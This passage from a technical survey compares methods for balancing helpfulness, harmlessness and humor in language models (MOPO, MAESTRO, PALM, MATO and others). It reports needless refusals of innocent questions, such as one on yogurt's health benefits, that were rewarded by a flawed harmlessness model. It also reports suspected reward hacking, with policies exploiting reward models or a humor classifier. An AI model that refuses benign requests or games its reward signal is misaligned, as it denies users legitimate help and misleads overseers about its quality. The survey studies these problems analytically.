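Both systems run the 7B base model for every token, so using fewer reward models reduces only part of the total time. Removing two reward models saved 9.43 seconds, or about 4.7 seconds each, so the base model and other fixed work must account for about 34 of PARM's 39 seconds. The model sizes lead to a similar estimate. GenARM runs 7 + 3 × 1.1 = 10.3 billion parameters per token and PARM runs 8.1 billion, a ratio of 1.27.

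The saving is greater when the reward models are large compared with the base model. In Xie and colleagues' test with 7B reward models and a 13B base model, the time to generate 128 tokens fell from 18.61 to 8.69 seconds, a 2.1-fold speed-up. The model sizes alone would suggest a 1.7-fold speed-up, so GenARM's implementation probably added some overhead. A threefold speed-up would require the base model to take almost no time.

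An operator with enough hardware could also run GenARM's three reward models in parallel, which would remove most of the difference in waiting time but not the difference in total computation. The reduction in trainable parameters is threefold either way.

### What a weight on harmlessness allows

Whoever sets the preference vector controls the model's safety as well as its style. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a user asked for help with a crime. The model refused when all the weight was on harmlessness, gave mostly lawful advice when the weights were equal, and helped when harmlessness had no weight.

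The model's behavior is less predictable at intermediate weights. Another user asked how to mistreat someone, and the model still made harmful suggestions when the weight on harmlessness was 0.4. At 0.7, it advised against the idea but included some suggestions.

A linear score can favor helping with a harmful request. Suppose helping scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and refusing scores (0, 1). With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, helping scores 0.6 and refusing scores 0.4. An operator could forbid low harmlessness weights, but the same weight would produce different levels of safety on different requests, depending on how much a refusal would reduce helpfulness. Someone who wants a certain level of safety has to set that level directly.

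### Minimum levels instead of weights

Agnihotri and colleagues do this with MOPO, which trains the language model itself. They also argue that users rarely know what a preference such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" implies. MOPO maximizes

P₁(π) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

subject to P_k(π) ≥ b_k for every other objective k. P_k is the average probability that a response from the policy π beats one from a comparison policy on objective k, and b_k is the minimum. The KL term keeps π close to a reference policy, and τ sets how strongly. With b = 0.6 for harmlessness, for example, the policy's responses have to win at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons on average.

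With one minimum, the solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor proportional to

e^((p + λq)/τ),

where p and q are the response's chances of winning on the main objective and on the other one. The multiplier λ rises while the policy misses the minimum and falls when it has room to spare. Suppose one response has p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, and another has p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. The factor favors the first response when λ is below 0.4 and the second when it is above.

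MOPO therefore also ends up with a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight. Its optimization problem is concave, so each of its solutions is also the best policy for some fixed λ. The same equivalence holds between a router's spending limit and its cost weight. Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless criticize other methods for combining the objectives into a single score, which they say cannot capture the whole front.

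A policy could also appear to meet the minimum only because the data overestimate its harmlessness. MOPO guards against this by using a pessimistic estimate of P_k, which is the lowest estimate it can get by reweighting the data within a limit on how far the reweighted data may differ from the original. Like OffMOB, MOPO uses a lower bound because it can't collect more data.

### How much protection the minimum gives

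The minimum applies to the average over all requests. If 5% of requests are dangerous, a policy that wins 63% of harmlessness comparisons on ordinary requests and only 20% on dangerous ones still averages 61%, so it meets a minimum of 60%. An operator who cares about dangerous requests would need a separate minimum for them. The minimum also depends on the comparison policy, so winning 60% of comparisons against a very harmful policy is weak evidence of safety.

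In practice, MOPO doesn't keep the minimum fixed. Agnihotri and colleagues say suitable values are usually unknown, so the algorithm regularly resets each minimum to a fraction of the level the policy reached earlier. If that level is 0.6 and the fraction is 0.9, the new minimum is 0.54. If the policy then falls to 0.54, the next minimum is about 0.49, and nothing in the rule prevents a further decline. This may help training, but a safety requirement needs a fixed value. In a separate test with fixed limits on response length, the average length stayed within the limits in every case.

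Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with PARM on five language models, with helpfulness as the main objective and a required minimum level of harmlessness. For PARM, they report the preference vector that gave the highest rewards.

| Language model | PARM: helpfulness, harmlessness | MOPO: helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
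| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO did better on both objectives with four of the five models, although the lead on phi-1.5 is well within the variation between runs. MOPO could also change the language model's own parameters, whereas PARM is designed to leave them frozen.

In a test on Zephyr-7B with humor as a third objective, MOPO scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humor and 0.17 on harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. PARM did better on harmlessness, the objective for which a minimum matters most. The rewards are reported without the minimums that applied, so they don't show whether MOPO's policies met them.

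MOPO is also less flexible than PARM after training. Agnihotri and colleagues traced MOPO's Pareto front by varying the minimum, which requires training the policy again for each new value. PARM can switch to a new preference vector for the next request.

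## Training one language model for every weighting of the objectives

In October 2026, Lee, Cho and Park presented MAESTRO in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. MAESTRO trains one language model once, and users then set the balance of objectives in the prompt. It doesn't need repeated training like MOPO or a second model like PARM.

Each prompt starts with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," followed by a short description of each objective and then the user's request. In one example, a user asked which animals to hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the trained model listed deer, ducks, elk and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

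### Learning from one scored response at a time

During training, the model generates one response to each prompt, and frozen reward models score the finished response on every objective. Training provides no scores for other responses, so this is a contextual bandit problem with vector rewards, and the objective weights are part of the context.

PPO trains the model, using the weighted sum of the scores as the reward. Extra outputs of the network predict the score on each objective, and PPO compares the actual scores with these predictions. Suppose a response scores 0.5 more than predicted on harmlessness and 1 less on helpfulness. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the weighted difference is +0.2, so PPO makes the response more probable. With equal weights it is −0.25, so PPO makes the response less probable. Unlike BaRP's baseline, these predictions depend on the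 weights.

With a linear score, a small change in the weights could make the model's behavior jump from one extreme to the other, as it did with arms A and C. MAESTRO's KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, prevents this. Suppose a request has only two possible responses, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model initially gives them equal probability. With MAESTRO's penalty coefficient of 0.2, the best policy chooses the first response 50% of the time when the first objective has a weight of 0.5, 73% at 0.6 and 88% at 0.7. The average outcome changes gradually, although each response is still one extreme or the other.

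### Which weights to practice on

BaRP draws its training weights uniformly, but Lee, Cho and Park found that for language models the best distribution for these weights depends on the objectives. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per objective. With two objectives and parameters of (1, 1), all weightings are equally likely. Larger parameters favor balanced weightings and smaller ones favor lopsided weightings. The chance that either objective gets more than 90% of the weight is 20% at (1, 1), 41% at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.2% at (5, 5).

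Of these three settings, (5, 5) gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the outcomes bunched together. The best setting also varied by benchmark for MO-ODPO, an earlier method that likewise writes sampled weights into the prompt. Its best Dirichlet parameter was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

Training on any fixed distribution of weightings can also neglect a small group of users. Suppose 10% of the weightings are hard to serve, and a change to the model loses 0.1 on those but gains 0.1 on the rest. The average rises by 0.08, so training favors the change even though it makes the worst-served users worse off.

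### An adversary that chooses the weights

MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. An adversary shifts it towards the weightings on which the model does worst, and the model then practices on those. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw eight requests, and a preference vector for each from the current distribution. Let the model respond, and score the responses on every objective.
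2. Replace each score with a soft rank, which is the average of σ(own score − other score) over the other seven responses. It is close to 1 for a response that clearly beats the rest and close to 0 for one that clearly loses.
3. Multiply each response's ranks by its own weights and add them up to get its payoff R.
4. Change the Dirichlet parameters so that weightings with low payoffs become more likely.
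5. Draw 64 requests with weights from the new distribution, and update the language model with PPO.

In step 4, each parameter α_i is multiplied by e^(−0.1·g_i), where g_i is the batch average of

(R − b)(log w_i − ℓ_i).

Here b is the average payoff in the batch, and ℓ_i is the average of log w_i under the current distribution. If responses with a high weight on objective i tend to have low payoffs, g_i is negative and α_i rises.

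Suppose the batch has only two responses and the parameters are (1, 1), for which ℓ is −1. The first response is for weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, and it scores 3 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness. The second is for weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and it scores 1 on both. Their soft ranks are 0.88 and 0.12 on harmlessness, and 0.27 and 0.73 on helpfulness. The payoffs are then 0.76 and 0.61, so the user who mostly wants helpfulness is served less well. The parameters change to about (0.995, 1.005), which raises the average training weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.503. A hundred changes of the same size would raise it to 0.74.

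Without the ranks, an objective with scores in the hundreds would determine almost all of the payoff. The ranks limit this effect but don't remove it. If the scores on one objective differ by only 0.1, their soft ranks in a batch of two are 0.525 and 0.475, so that objective still has little influence. In a test, rescaling each score by its known range worked about as well, so the main advantage of ranks is that they don't require knowing the ranges in advance. The language model still trains on the raw scores, so equal weights favor the objective whose scores vary most, as with LEMUR.

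A more basic problem is that a low payoff doesn't always mean the model could do better. With arms A and C, a user with equal weights can get at most 0.5, while a user who cares about only one objective can get 1. The adversary would keep choosing balanced weights even if the model already got the best possible score for them. The gap between the model's score and the best achievable score would be a better guide, but finding the best score would take a separate training run for each weighting.

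Lee, Cho and Park report that weighted scores are lowest near the middle and that the adversary concentrates there. This makes it puzzling that MAESTRO did so much better than the fixed (5, 5) distribution on humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO may benefit from starting with uniform weights and narrowing them only gradually.

The case for using an adversary depends on experiments, because the theory doesn't establish whether the adversary is worthwhile. If one model could serve every weighting as well as a dedicated model could, it would also be optimal under any fixed distribution of weightings, and the adversary would be unnecessary. The adversary can therefore help only when the model's capacity or training time is limited. Lee, Cho and Park also describe their update as a heuristic.

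### How other methods take in the preference

The table shows how MAESTRO and the five methods in its main comparison use the preference vector. The training times are for harmlessness and helpfulness on one dataset, BeaverTails.

| Method | How the preference enters | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | A separate training run for each weighting | 11 | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | Averages the parameters of specialists | 2 | 18.53 |
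| Bone Soups | Merges specialists trained on mixed objectives | 2 | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | 1 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | Part of the network's parameters | 1 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | 1 | 8.95 |

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (MORLHF) is the simplest method. Each of its 11 runs took about 9.3 hours. MAESTRO takes about as long as one of those runs, so it saves time once an operator needs a second weighting.

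Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, use supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. They score existing responses, write the scores into the prompts, and train the model to reproduce each response from its prompt, so that it learns what responses with particular scores look like. They then prompt the model for high-scoring responses, discard those below the 70th percentile on every objective, and train it further on the rest.

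When the model is used, the method converts the user's weights into target scores. With two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 0.5 gets the highest score in the training data as its target. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second target is 60% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. With equal weights, both targets are at the maximum, even if no response can reach both. The method also requires the range of each reward.

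*Panacea* (2024) uses a form of LoRA in which each change to a parameter matrix is a sum of several patterns, each with its own strength. Training sets most of the strengths, and the preference vector sets the rest. Panacea therefore changes parameters for each user, as PARM does, but in the main language model.

For each sampled preference vector, MO-ODPO has the model write two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted score as the winner, and trains on the pair with DPO. If one response scores (2, 1) and the other (1, 0), the first wins under every weighting, so training on the pair doesn't teach the model how to trade one objective against the other. When Lee, Cho and Park tried MO-ODPO on their base model, the outcomes barely varied with the weights. They attribute this to their setting, since MO-ODPO had produced a wide front in its original experiments, which used a larger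 model and longer training.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOC, which also writes the weights into the prompt but trains on 11 preset weightings. MOC adds a penalty to PPO when the average reward vector is far from the preference vector. He, Yang and colleagues argue that linear weights alone often let one objective dominate. In a simple game where a player can fish or gather wood, policies trained on linear weights mostly did only one, while MOC's policies followed the requested proportions.

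The penalty treats weights as target scores, so it can favor worse outcomes. For weights of (0.7, 0.3), rewards of (0.7, 0.3) incur no penalty, but rewards of (2, 1.5) do, although they are better on both objectives. In practice, MOC still produced good fronts. On humor and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.8 for MORLHF and 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its lead was much smaller, with 10.2 for MOC and 9.3 for Rewards-in-Context.

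*Bone Soups* (2025) trains each specialist on a mixture of objectives, such as weights of (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7), rather than on a single objective as rewarded soups does. It then merges the specialists' parameters in proportions that account for these mixtures. For weights of (0.6, 0.4), for example, the merged model would take 75% of the first specialist and 25% of the second. In the paper's own test on Reddit summaries, Bone Soups clearly beat rewarded soups and MOD. Rewards-in-Context had a higher hypervolume but produced only six distinct points on its front and followed preferences poorly.

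### Results with LLaMA-2-7B

Lee, Cho and Park used LLaMA-2-7B as the base for every method. They tested on two sets of user requests, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on summarizing Reddit posts. Many of the BeaverTails requests are harmful. The table gives averages over five runs. "Worst" is the lowest weighted score at any tested weighting.

| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Humor–helpful: hypervolume | Worst | Reddit: hypervolume | Worst |
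|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | 1.47 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 1.32 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 | 1.48 | −0.28 |

On the first two pairs of objectives, both from BeaverTails, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 12% and 27% higher than that of Bone Soups, the next best method, and the worst-served users gained even more. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Bone Soups. Lee, Cho and Park left out one of its steps because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. They also used specialist weights of 0.7 and 0.3 because the front collapsed at the original paper's recommended 0.6. But MAESTRO also had the better front at each of three learning rates.

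MAESTRO also matched or beat MORLHF. This is surprising, because a model trained for one weighting should perform at least as well on that weighting as a shared model. The MORLHF runs probably did not reach the best achievable policies. MAESTRO's descriptions of the objectives may also have helped, since removing them narrowed its front.

In a comparison on HH-RLHF, the adversary improved on the best fixed distribution only modestly for harmlessness and helpfulness, but much more for humor and helpfulness. However, all three fixed distributions treated the two objectives equally. A fixed distribution that favored one objective might have worked as well as the adversary, though finding it would have taken several training runs.

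On the Reddit task, MAESTRO essentially tied with Bone Soups on hypervolume, and three of the four other methods did better than MAESTRO for their worst-served users. The two objectives, summary quality and faithfulness to the post, hardly conflict. Their reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly the same response at every weighting, and even the separate MORLHF models differed only slightly. The task is therefore a weak test of how well a method handles trade-offs.

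A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could also follow weights for humor and helpfulness. When only the prompt changed, it covered most of the front for this new pair, and its outcomes spanned a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. This tested only one new objective, since helpfulness was in both pairs.

LLaMA-2-7B was released in 2023, and newer models follow such prompts much better without special training. Responses were also limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for the thorough answers that the helpfulness objective is meant to reward.

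### Testing with other reward models

All these scores came from the reward models used in training, so reward hacking could have inflated them. Lee, Cho and Park therefore rescored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. They suggest that Rewards-in-Context had learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models instead of the qualities those scores are meant to measure. But it already had the lowest hypervolume on BeaverTails for this pair of objectives, so it may just have been poorly trained. In He and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as MORLHF.

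The new reward models also revealed a flaw that affected every method. After training on HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, and the new one penalized them. MAESTRO's adversary can't correct this kind of error because its payoffs come from the same reward models.

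There was no such test for humor, where MAESTRO had its largest lead. The humor score comes from a small classifier that favors brief, casual replies, and MAESTRO's prompt describes humor as keeping the response brief and casual, with quick questions or playful asides. A high score may therefore show that the model has learned to write short answers rather than funny ones.

### A few policies instead of one adjustable model

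An operator may not need a model that accepts every weighting. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, proposed in April 2026 to choose a small portfolio of policies instead. Their algorithm, PALM, guarantees that for every preference vector w the portfolio contains a policy whose weighted score is at least

(1 − ε) · (best achievable score for w) − δ,

where ε and δ are tolerances. The score can include a KL penalty, and the relative guarantee requires the best scores to be non-negative.

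PALM starts with a grid of weightings. It trains a policy for one of them, checks which others that policy serves well enough, and trains another policy only if some weightings are still not served. At the end, it removes redundant policies.

The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights, so the best scores at two weightings put an upper limit on the best score at any weighting between them. This limit is often enough to show that an existing policy is good enough, even when the best score at its weights is unknown. Suppose the best score is 2.0 for weights (1, 0) and 1.8 for (0.6, 0.4). Weights of (0.8, 0.2) lie halfway between, so the best score there is at most 1.9. If an existing policy scores 1.85 at those weights, training a new one could gain at most 0.05.

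With d objectives, the portfolio contains at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where smaller μ and α mean tighter tolerances. For two objectives, μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this is about 1,100 policies, far too many to be useful. In practice, PALM needed far fewer. In a test with four objectives, the grid had 14,911 weightings, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies and kept five. Across four tasks, its largest portfolios had between three and six policies. They usually covered the possible weightings better than the same number of evenly spaced or randomly chosen policies, although PALM trained more policies than it kept.

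Evenly spaced weights can be wasteful. When Kim and colleagues asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, its response at equal weights was almost the same as at one of the extremes. The weights PALM selected, about 0.70 and 0.30, produced a clearly different response.

The guarantee is relative to the best policies that the operator's training method can produce, and it depends on the reward models. If those models reward needless refusals, the policies in the portfolio will refuse needlessly. But an operator can review five policies thoroughly before release, and users can compare example responses instead of guessing at numerical weights. A portfolio therefore seems a better fit when each setting needs a safety review. An operator could also combine the two approaches by using PALM to choose a few weightings of a trained MAESTRO model to offer as presets.

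### Balancing the objectives while the model writes

In May 2026, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, presented a method that needs no training or reward models. For each token, it runs the language model once with no stated objective and once for each objective, with a prompt that describes only that one. If a token has probability 0.2 with the prompt for humor and 0.1 without it, its humor reward is log 2, multiplied by a constant. MATO adds up these rewards over the response so far. It then sets the weight on objective k in proportion to

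w_k · e^(−R_k/τ),

where w_k is the user's weight, R_k is the total reward so far, and τ controls how far the weights can move. Finally, it combines the probabilities from the different prompts using the new weights and adjusts the result in 80 small steps, mostly to strengthen the effect of the prompts.

MATO's adjustment resembles MAESTRO's adversary, but it balances objectives within one response instead of across users. It can also override the user's weights. If those weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards so far are 2 and 0, and τ is 1, as in the experiments, the weights for the next token are 0.55 and 0.45. Since the reward totals can keep growing as the response gets longer, the user's weights may matter less and less. In a small test, giving more weight to recent tokens improved the results.

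Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 requests, each with four preferences, such as a style or level of expertise. GPT-4o scored how well each response met each preference on a scale from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-8B, MATO averaged 4.30, compared with 4.19 for listing the preferences in the prompt and 3.66 for not mentioning them. With a capable model, listing the preferences in the prompt therefore provides most of the benefit.

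Prompting gave less control over the balance between objectives. When Luo and colleagues varied the weights on humor and helpfulness, prompting produced good responses but an uneven Pareto front. MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD produced smoother fronts but generally lower scores. MATO had the best front of the methods that need no training.

They also argue that trained policies are more prone to exploit weaknesses in reward models. In one example, they asked for a story about nuclear physics with a weight of 0.7 on humor. The MORLHF model repeatedly said that it wasn't an expert, without making a joke, while MATO wrote about a scientist who tries to turn breakfast cereal into energy. MATO never trains on the reward models, so it has less opportunity to exploit them. But a few selected examples can't show how common the problem is. The trained policies' low scores also suggest that some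 of them were poorly trained, since successful exploitation should raise the score. Still, the example is relevant to MAESTRO, which trained on the same humor classifier.

MATO moves computation from training to use. It took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for MORLHF, which needed about 144 hours of training. At those speeds, MATO's extra generation time equals MORLHF's training time after about 4.7 million tokens, or 9,400 responses of 500 tokens each. For Rewards-in-Context, which trained in only 3.4 hours, the two are equal after about 220 responses. MATO therefore makes most sense for objectives that change often or that few people use.
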